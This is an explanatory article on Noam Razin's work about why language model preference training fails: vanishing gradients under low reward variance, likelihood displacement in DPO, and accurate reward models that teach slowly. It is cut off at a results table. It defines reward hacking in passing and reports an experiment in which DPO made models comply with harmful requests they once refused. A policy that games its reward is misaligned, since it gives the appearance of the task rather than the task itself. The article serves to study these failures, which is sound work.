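# Noam Razin's optimization-centered view of language model alignment failures

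## How models are trained on preferences, and the vanishing gradient result of 2023

Noam Razin is a machine learning theorist who studies what happens during training when developers adjust a language model to human preferences. Developers do this after the model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. When the results are poor, people usually suspect the inputs to training, such as mislabelled answers or a training score that poorly measures what people want. Razin's papers since 2023 point to another cause, the gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's parameters that shift probability from some responses to others. These steps can stall, or can shift probability toward the wrong responses, even when every label is correct or the score ranks every response as a human would.

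In a 2025 talk, *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*, Razin made the case against the two most common training methods. Reinforcement learning can be very slow because its objective is nearly flat around the starting model. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reinforcement learning, can lower the probability of the responses that annotators preferred. In a job talk that December, *Fundamentals of Aligning General-Purpose AI*, Razin said that both wasted training and safety risks were at stake. The papers use the phrase "an optimization perspective" only for their work on reward models, so the claim that they all take this view is an inference from what they share.

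Razin studied the theory of neural network training before working on language models. The CV on Razin's website lists a PhD at Tel Aviv University from 2019 to 2024 under Nadav Cohen, and several papers from those years are about which solution gradient training settles on when many would fit the data equally well. The first paper discussed here came out of a 2023 internship at Apple on "optimization pitfalls in reinforcement finetuning of language models". In 2024 Razin moved to Princeton as a postdoctoral fellow, hosted by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora. Razin's homepage advertised a job search for 2025/26. In April 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which Razin co-wrote with Shang, Strauss and others, still listed Princeton as Razin's affiliation.

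### Two ways to train on preferences

A language model reads a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt. Researchers also call the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution over actions.

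The simplest way to adjust a policy is supervised finetuning (SFT). Someone writes a good response y to each prompt x, and training lowers the loss −ln π(y|x), which makes that response more likely. But good responses are expensive to write, and some aims are hard to express this way. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of making outputs less toxic or biased. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

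Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons in two steps. Developers start by fitting a reward model r(x, y), a network that gives each response a score, so that the preferred response y⁺ in each pair scores above the dispreferred y⁻. The standard loss for a pair is −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then train the policy to score highly without straying far from the model they began with. For each prompt the objective, in the form that *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses, is

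J(x) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)).

The expectation is over responses sampled from the policy, and π₀ is the reference model, normally the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence.

Policy gradient methods carry out the second step. The oldest, REINFORCE, samples responses and updates the parameters to increase expected reward. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), modern methods such as PPO and GRPO keep this core and add a KL penalty, better estimates of how good each response is, and limits on how much one batch of samples can be used.

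Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Solving for r gives λ · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses. Substituting into the reward model's loss, with the customary β for λ, yields a loss on the policy itself:

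−ln σ( β · ln[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · ln[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimizing the loss widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred responses. The loss constrains only this gap, so both probabilities can fall while the loss improves. Razin and others studied this possibility in 2024.

Most discussion of how this training fails concerns the reward. Researchers usually assume that human preferences reflect an unknown ground truth reward, and that the reward model is a proxy for it. If the proxy gives bad responses a high score, a policy that maximizes the proxy will produce them. This is reward hacking, which Shang and colleagues call arguably the best-known consequence of an imperfect proxy. On this account, the remedy is better labels and more accurate reward models. The 2023 paper found an obstacle that remains even when the reward is exactly right.

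### Why the gradient vanishes

The smallest example has one prompt, a fixed list of possible responses, and a separate logit for each of them that training can adjust freely. Theorists call this a tabular softmax policy. Let one response be correct, with reward 1, and all the others wrong, with reward 0. If the correct response has probability p, the expected reward V is also p. Differentiating V with respect to the logit of a response y gives

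π(y) · (r(y) − V).

The term in brackets is the response's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. For the correct response, the whole expression equals p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this gradient is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so the push toward the correct response is about 250 times weaker when the policy almost never produces it. The correct response's advantage is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1, but it is multiplied by π(y), which is only 0.001. The wrong responses barely move either, because their rewards are very close to the average and so their advantages are close to zero. In SFT, by contrast, the gradient of −ln p with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.999 at p = 0.001, because taking the logarithm divides out the small probability.

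In this example, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward, and the connection holds well beyond this example. For a given prompt, reward variance is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the expected reward, with responses drawn from the current policy. It measures how much the reward varies among the responses the policy is likely to give. (Reinforcement learning researchers also use "variance" for the noise in gradients estimated from few samples, which is a separate quantity.) The 2023 paper uses the square root of reward variance, the reward standard deviation.

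For any policy, the gradient of expected reward is the average, over sampled responses, of the advantage times the gradient of ln π(y|x). Suppose that nearly all the probability sits on responses with nearly the same reward. Their advantages are then close to zero, whatever that common reward is. Some excellent response may exist with a large advantage, but it enters the average with its own tiny weight. Nothing of any size is left. Razin and colleagues turn this into a bound:

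‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(x)^(2/3).

L is the length of the response in tokens, STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward for the prompt, and γ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's logits to its parameters. As STD(x) goes to zero, the gradient must also go to zero. The right-hand side does not include the expected reward V(x), so the gradient is as small for a prompt on which the policy always does badly as for one on which it always does well.

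The bound is loose. In the tabular example with p = 0.001, it allows a gradient of length 0.6, but the true length is below 0.0015. Low variance guarantees a small gradient, but high variance does not guarantee a large one. Theorists already knew that gradients vanish for a softmax policy that puts almost all its probability on one action. This rarely happens with language models, which spread probability over many phrasings. The theorem also covers the more plausible case of a policy that spreads its probability over thousands of different outputs that are all about equally poor.

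PPO, the method most people used for RLHF at the time, maximizes a substitute for expected reward that limits how far the policy can move before new samples replace the old ones. The paper shows that the gradients of the substitute and of expected reward differ by at most a multiple of the distance between the current policy and the one that produced the samples. That distance is zero at the start of every PPO iteration, so PPO has the same vanishing gradient problem. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of a whole batch rather than of each prompt, so a prompt with low reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others in the batch.

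According to the paper, low variance on a bad prompt is likely when training has to reverse something the model already does, or when the task looks unlike the pretraining text. A large part of safety training's purpose is to reverse existing behavior. If a model complies with a harmful request 999 times in 1,000, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the tabular arithmetic above applies unchanged.

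### The experiments

To measure how common such prompts are, the team used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text generation datasets that Ramamurthy and colleagues published for reinforcement learning on language models. The models were GPT-2 and T5-base, both small even for 2023. For samples of 5,000 training prompts, the team drew ten responses per prompt from the pretrained model and computed the mean and standard deviation of the reward. They then trained with PPO and, separately, with SFT on the reference answers.

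In three of the seven datasets, NarrativeQA (questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen, a considerable number of prompts had almost no reward variance and a low mean reward. Manual inspection showed that the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, and these continuations all scored about equally badly. Hardly any prompts had this problem in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews where the task is roughly to continue the text.

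PPO then changed mean reward least on the low-variance prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under SFT. On ToTTo, it was 0.46 under PPO and 0.16 under SFT. On IMDB, it was 0.72 under both methods, because most low-variance prompts there already had high rewards and little room to improve. Across the seven datasets, the more low-variance prompts there were, the worse PPO did relative to SFT.

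These are correlations, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that poor exploration could also explain them. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so PPO may never have sampled a good one, even if the exact gradient might have been usable. They therefore built settings where they could compute the exact gradient, using classification datasets with few labels (MNIST and CIFAR10 for images, STS-B for sentence similarity). In a mock pretraining phase, they gave each example several randomly chosen labels and trained the network until it spread its probability about evenly over them. In the finetuning phase, one label earned a reward of 1 and every other label −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was one that pretraining had left out, so every label the network was likely to output scored −1.

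With exact gradients, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on the low-variance examples in a reasonable time, but had no difficulty with the rest. SFT solved both kinds quickly. The exact gradient takes in the reward of every label, so reinforcement learning had the same information about the correct answer as SFT. The two objectives differ in how much weight they give that information. Reinforcement learning also failed in a variant where the low-variance examples began with a fairly high expected reward, as the theorem predicts.

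For linear models on orthonormal inputs, the paper also proves a bound on the difference in speed. The time that reinforcement learning needs to make the correct label the most likely one grows at least in proportion to 1/STD², while the time SFT needs grows at most in proportion to ln(1/STD). With an initial standard deviation of 0.03, these expressions are about 1,100 and 3.5, ignoring constants. The paper acknowledges that this setting is far from a language model, and its experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

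### What helped, and what did not

The team tested three standard adjustments that might improve PPO, each at several strengths. On NarrativeQA, the default configuration reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 gave at best 0.053. Raising the temperature, which flattens the output distribution, gave at best 0.077. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping that distribution spread out, gave at best 0.080. Running SFT before PPO gave 0.537.

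The failures are consistent with the theory. A higher learning rate scales up every prompt's contribution to the update, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute a negligible share. Temperature and entropy bonuses shift probability to other responses, but with so many possible responses, these are very unlikely to be better.

Running SFT before reinforcement learning was already common practice. The paper contributed an explanation for why this works, which is that SFT moves prompts out of the flat region. If so, a little SFT should be enough. On NarrativeQA, after 40% of the usual SFT steps on 1% of the labelled inputs, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full SFT phase. The number of low-variance prompts also dropped considerably.

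This is good evidence that a full SFT phase was unnecessary on that dataset, but weaker evidence about why the short one worked. A few hundred examples also teach a model to answer the question instead of continuing the passage, which one would expect to help regardless of reward variance. The two explanations are largely compatible, since learning the task is what makes some responses score better than others, but the experiment does not separate them. Razin and colleagues claim only that the benefit comes "at least partially" from fixing vanishing gradients. They also note that they used small to moderate models and no rewards learned from human feedback, so they did not test RLHF itself. That gap led to the question of what a reward model must be like to train a policy well, which Razin, Wang and colleagues took up in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

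### Reward variance in later practice

By 2026 the GRUE experiments were dated. Models were far larger, and much reinforcement learning had moved from imitating reference texts to solving math and coding problems, where a program checks the answer and the reward is often 1 or 0. This made the tabular example more relevant. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of a 1-or-0 reward is p(1 − p). This is zero for problems the model always or never solves, so they yield no gradient.

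In slides from 2025, Razin lists several methods that use reward variance to choose training data. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster et al., 2025) favors questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to responses. It generates many for each prompt, then updates the model on the subset whose rewards vary most. Other methods on the list change the rewards or the update rule to raise the variance. These methods are evidence that the measure is useful in practice, but they don't all derive from the 2023 paper, since preferring tasks of medium difficulty is an old idea in reinforcement learning.

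GRPO, now a common choice for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. In the formula given in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a small constant). This division reduces the vanishing gradient problem because, unlike Adam's rescaling, it is applied separately to each prompt. With the true mean and standard deviation, the gradient on the correct logit becomes the square root of p(1 − p), so going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.001 weakens it about 16-fold instead of 250-fold. But groups are small in practice. That study used four responses per prompt, and at p = 0.001 all four are wrong 99.6% of the time, which leaves every advantage in the group at zero even after the division.

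Choosing prompts by reward variance saves computation by skipping prompts on which training would change nothing, but it also skips some prompts where the model is uniformly bad. Improving on those requires changing either the starting policy, as SFT does, or the reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that training is hard when the reward arrives only at the end of a response. It also proves that the requirement on the base model is much weaker with feedback during the response, since the model then only has to predict the next token well, not the entire sequence.

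Developers still have to decide how much SFT to do. In his slides, Razin compares the 1% result with Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, whose developers he says kept only 5% of their SFT data to get the most out of RLHF. The similarity is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that Meta drew on the 2023 paper or that reward variance was the reason. Developers also prune SFT data to improve its quality, and imitating too many examples can make a model's responses vary too little for reinforcement learning to improve them.

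## 2024: why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

The 2023 bound on vanishing gradients does not apply to DPO, because DPO does not maximize an expected reward over sampled responses. But DPO's loss constrains only the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so both responses can become less likely. By 2024, several groups had noticed that this happens often.

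Their explanations differed. Tajwar and colleagues suspected limited model capacity, or interference between many training examples. Pal and colleagues pointed to pairs of long responses that differ in only a few tokens. Rafailov and colleagues blamed the SFT phase that usually comes before DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the phenomenon "likelihood displacement" and showed that it can happen without any of these conditions.

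Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the preferred response loses goes to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses that mean the opposite. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. This may be why earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower scores on math and reasoning benchmarks.

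### One prompt and one token

To rule out the earlier explanations, Razin and colleagues made the task about as simple as preference training can be. Each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model would say it. The preferred and dispreferred responses were single tokens, such as No and Never. After a short SFT phase, the team ran 100 steps of DPO separately on each of ten randomly chosen prompts. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

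The preferred token still lost probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was benign because the probability moved to other spellings, such as a lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and Yes rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Sure over Yes, Sure fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained probability included Maybe, No and Never. Preferred tokens also lost probability in models that had skipped SFT, but of those models, only Gemma-2B shifted probability to opposite or unrelated tokens.

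These figures give the largest fall between any two training steps, averaged over runs, rather than the change from the start of training to the end. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, the probability of No fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at one stage, but after 100 steps it was about 0.84 higher than at the start. The paper's formal definition of displacement compares the model before and after training, so the Gemma-2B runs do not meet it. The tests are therefore good evidence that displacement does not require many examples, long responses or SFT, but weaker evidence that training leaves a model giving the opposite answer.

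### Why the preferred token can fall

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of ln π(y⁺|x) and ln π(y⁻|x) with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, and the two log-probabilities change by approximately

Δ ln π(y⁺|x) ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

Δ ln π(y⁻|x) ≈ C · (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²),

where C is positive and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. With C = 1, the preferred log-probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred one by 4. The gap widens by 3, as DPO intends, but both responses have become less likely.

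The remaining question is when the inner product is large. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector W_z, the token unembedding, for each token z in its vocabulary. The token's logit is ⟨W_z, h⟩. In a real network, all the hidden embeddings come from the same parameters, which makes it hard to analyze how they change during training. Razin and colleagues therefore treat each text's hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change directly. Theorists have used this simplification, called the unconstrained features model, to study other questions about deep networks. The analysis also covers only the instantaneous direction of change.

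For a single prompt with single-token responses, the rate of change of ln π(y⁺|x) is then a positive number times

⟨W⁺ − W̄, W⁺ − W⁻⟩ + (1 − π⁺ + π⁻) · ‖h‖².

Here W⁺ and W⁻ are the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, π⁺ and π⁻ are their probabilities, and W̄ is the average unembedding weighted by the current probabilities. The ‖h‖² term comes from training the unembeddings and is never negative. The inner product comes from moving the hidden embedding and can be negative.

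A three-token example shows how this happens. The unembeddings are No (2, −1), Never (2, −2) and Yes (2, 1), and the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. (These probabilities require a third coordinate, which is the same for No and Never and so cancels in what follows.) If we hold the unembeddings fixed and train the model to prefer No over Never, the hidden embedding moves in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's, which is (0, 1). One full step in that direction changes each token's logit by the second coordinate of its unembedding.

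| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

"No" was 6 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 16 times as likely, so the preference loss has improved, but the model now mostly answers "Yes". "No" and "Never" have nearly everything in common. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share, including whatever makes both negative answers, and leaves a direction that happens to favor "Yes".

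Something similar holds in real models. Razin and colleagues split W⁺ − W⁻ into a part along W⁺ and a part perpendicular to it. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the part along No had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part 3.14. Moving the hidden embedding along W⁺ − W⁻ therefore has almost no effect on No's logit. It most increases the logits of tokens whose unembeddings point in the same direction. Since unembeddings often encode meaning linearly, those tokens can be unrelated to No or opposite in meaning.

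The example leaves out the ‖h‖² term, which matters with numbers this small. If the unembeddings were trainable at the same rate, the probability of No would initially rise. The paper also proves that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the preferred token can never lose probability in this one-token setting.

### From tokens to whole responses

Responses with many tokens add another source of displacement. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so when DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred response's tokens, the change to the unembeddings also affects positions in the preferred response with similar hidden embeddings. Raising the probability of the preferred response's tokens also affects its other positions, usually making the response more likely.

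The exact expression adds up inner products between hidden embeddings at every pair of positions. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that the team checked, so they set all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

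CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖².

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ measures how similarly the model represents the two responses. Subtracting ‖S⁺‖², the similarity of the preferred response to itself, accounts for the upward push. If S⁺ is (3, 0), an S⁻ of (4, 1) gives a score of 12 − 9 = 3, and an S⁻ of (−1, 3) gives −3 − 9 = −12. The theory predicts more displacement from the first pair.

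Setting every coefficient to 1 is crude when nearly a third of them are negative, so the CHES score needs experimental support. Razin and colleagues ranked preference pairs by CHES score for three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) and two datasets (UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm). They took 512 pairs around each of the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher CHES scores caused more displacement, without exception, in all three models. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest.

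Two other similarity measures did much worse. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested. The other was the inner product of the final hidden embeddings. In subsets chosen by these measures, preferred responses almost always gained probability, whatever the subset's percentile.

It is unclear how much of the score's success comes from response length, because the comparison did not include a ranking by length alone. Inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores also tended to have longer dispreferred responses. For the refusal experiment, the team used a length-normalized version that divides ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ by the product of the two response lengths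 and ‖S⁺‖² by the square of the preferred response's length.

### Training a model to refuse

That experiment tested whether displacement could do harm in a realistic task. The team took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred over a non-refusal, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

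On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

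Since the models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. A pair such as "I cannot write that email" and "I can't help you with that" is similar to the pair "No" and "Never", but with longer responses. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

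For each model, the team used the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, which probably made the effect larger. This is a reasonable way to tune training, but developers who watched the refusal rate would have stopped or slowed down much earlier.

The team then compared three remedies. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the probability of preferred responses. They replaced the pairs with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each consisting of one refusal and one non-refusal that people had labelled. And they kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did. The change in the average log-probability of preferred responses shows a different pattern:

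| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |

After filtering, the preferred responses still became much less likely. A fall of 27.7 in log-probability makes a given wording about a trillion times less likely, but the models refused more often. The probability presumably went to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. For safety, where the probability goes matters much more than whether one particular refusal becomes rarer. The CHES score measures only how much the preferred response loses. Razin and colleagues give an expression for which responses gain, but they say its terms are hard to interpret for general responses and leave the question open.

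The filtered set also had fewer than 20 pairs, 5% of roughly 370 training prompts. Training on so few should change the model less, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.

### Are the data to blame?

The refusal experiment supports Razin's broader case that correct labels are not enough, since no label ranked compliance above refusal, and breaking ties at random instead of with a reward model gave similar results. The data were still part of the problem. Razin and colleagues favor data selection as the remedy, and they advise curating pairs with "sufficiently distinct preferences".

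But whether a pair is harmful depends on the model and the loss. The CHES score uses the model's own embeddings, so training on the same two refusals may harm one model but not another. And training on the full set of pairs did not lower the refusal rate once the loss included an SFT term.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, focus on the loss. They start from the same two equations for the change in log-probability and show that the change for each response depends on the other response's gradient, which they call "gradient entanglement." DPO and many of its variants specify only the margin between the two log-probabilities, not whether each should rise or fall. When the team trained models to summarize posts, both log-probabilities tended to fall in Llama-3 8B and to rise in Mistral 7B. A rise in both is a separate safety problem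 if training is meant to suppress the dispreferred response.

Their analysis shows that, for each loss, the preferred response becomes more likely as long as ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is at most (d⁺/d⁻) · ‖g⁺‖², where d⁺ and d⁻ are the weights the loss gives to the two gradients. In DPO the weights are equal. An SFT term increases d⁺, so the condition can hold for pairs that are more similar. Yuan and colleagues also found that responses with more tokens in common have a larger inner product, even though the inner products at individual tokens can be small or negative. They suggest normalizing the two gradients, or applying the loss only to selected tokens.

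The two groups agree on the mechanism and on the importance of similarity, but they differ on what to change. The refusal experiment supports changing the data, but it involved two small models and a few hundred prompts, which is too little to settle the matter.

In 2024, Ren and Sutherland offered another explanation, based on the learning dynamics of finetuning. They found that when training pushes down a response, most of the freed probability goes to outputs that were already likely. They called this the squeezing effect and proposed it as the cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues object that Ren and Sutherland analyzed a model with a fixed hidden embedding, where the preferred token's probability can never fall because the upward push on it always outweighs the squeezing. Squeezing is therefore not enough to explain displacement in that setting, but it could still help explain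 where the probability goes in a full network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists squeezing as a separate pattern, alongside a general fall in both probabilities and an especially severe fall for responses that were already unlikely.

### What others built on it

Razin's 2025 slides list several methods that this work inspired, including DPO-Shift, ComPO and AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the reward in the loss. ComPO responds directly to the advice to filter out pairs of similar responses, on the grounds that these pairs still contain useful information. It makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and records whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. The test checks each probability separately, so a change that only widens the gap between them does not pass.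 *ComPO* (2025) selects the pairs that need this treatment using a log-likelihood measure, which it describes as weaker than CHES but easy to compute. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and reported evidence "consistent with mitigating likelihood displacement".

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, also argue against discarding pairs. They call a pair difficult if its two responses received nearly equal quality ratings. DPO did worse on difficult pairs than on easy ones, but using SFT on the preferred responses of the most difficult pairs worked better than discarding those pairs. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the easy pairs and then SFT to the difficult ones. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval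 2 from 9.4% under DPO to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%. This is not a direct test of CHES filtering, because two responses with equal ratings can still have very different hidden embeddings.

Other work in 2026 changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived, and *ACPO* addresses displacement in models that handle images as well as text. Both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves, and by October 2026 *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* treated this as a basic property of DPO.

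The CHES score itself has been adopted less widely. ComPO and MixDPO both sort pairs by measures that take less compute. There appears to be no published test of CHES on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues also left open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction following, where they expect displacement to be mostly benign.

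## 2025: why an accurate reward model can still teach badly

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but developers who use RLHF have to train or choose one. They usually compare candidates by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the human labels. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy. Accuracy is easy to measure because it needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs and no policy training. It is also relevant, because if a reward model ranks responses correctly, a policy that earns higher scores should give better responses.

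By early 2025, several groups had found that more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues explained this using the 2023 result that gradients vanish when reward variance is low. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples from the policy, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly but score them so close together that the policy has almost no gradient to learn from.

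A small example shows how. Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Probability | Ground truth reward | Accurate scores | Misranked scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The accurate scores put all three pairs in the right order. But A and B make up 99.9% of what the policy produces, and their scores are nearly the same, so the reward variance is about 0.001. The misranked scores wrongly put B above C, but the scores for A and B are far apart, so the variance is about 0.25. In a tabular policy, where each response has its own logit, the gradient on B's logit is about 0.002 with the accurate scores and 0.25 with the misranked ones.

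With the misranked scores, the policy therefore moves quickly from A to B, and its expected ground truth reward rises from 0.25 toward 0.5. The reward doesn't rise further because these scores rank B above C. The accurate scores would eventually lead the policy to C and a ground truth reward of 1, but much more slowly. The misranked scores produce a better policy only if training ends early, which it usually does in practice, since developers commonly run policy gradient for only a few epochs to limit reward hacking.

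### Three theorems about training time

Razin and colleagues prove three theorems about how long training takes. All three assume exact gradients and very small steps, so "time" is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

One theorem covers any language model that computes token probabilities with a softmax. To raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount, training needs a time of at least

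t ≥ K · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts, with responses from the initial policy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The bound holds for any reward one cares to measure, including the ground truth, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any standard. The 2023 bound on the gradient was not enough to prove this, since a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The new proof shows that higher derivatives also vanish when the variance is low, which rules out a fast escape.

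K depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the response length and how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. K shrinks with the square of the response length, so for responses of several hundred tokens the bound is far too small to predict real training times. The bound shows the direction of the effect, but estimating its size requires the experiments.

The other two theorems hold only for tabular policies, because they also require proving that some reward models train the policy quickly, which is much harder for a neural network. According to one of them, for any initial policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in ground truth reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly, but its scores lie within a tiny interval. The inaccurate model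 gives one good response a score of 1 and everything else scores near zero, in the wrong order. "Quickly" here means in a time of at most a constant divided by the initial probability of that good response, so training can still take long if the initial policy almost never produces it. A more general version of the theorem allows almost any two levels of accuracy. The theorem implies only that accuracy alone doesn't determine the speed of training, not that accurate reward models are bad at training policies.

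The remaining theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose Y and Z are both good responses, but one reward model gives a high score only to Y and another only to Z. A policy that often produces Y and almost never Z will improve quickly with the reward model that favors Y and extremely slowly with the one that favors Z. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces Z and almost never Y. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't account for this dependence.

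### Training Pythia with reward models of different quality

To test the theory, the team used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a simulated ground truth. They used its scores to relabel UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with pairs of responses. The policy was Pythia-2.8B after SFT. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy (on-policy) instead of UltraFeedback (off-policy). They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking but removes nearly all the variance on those prompts.

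They then scaled each reward model so that its rewards had a total variance of 1 across all prompts and responses. The reward variance below is therefore roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. They trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a policy gradient method.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
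|---|---|---|---|
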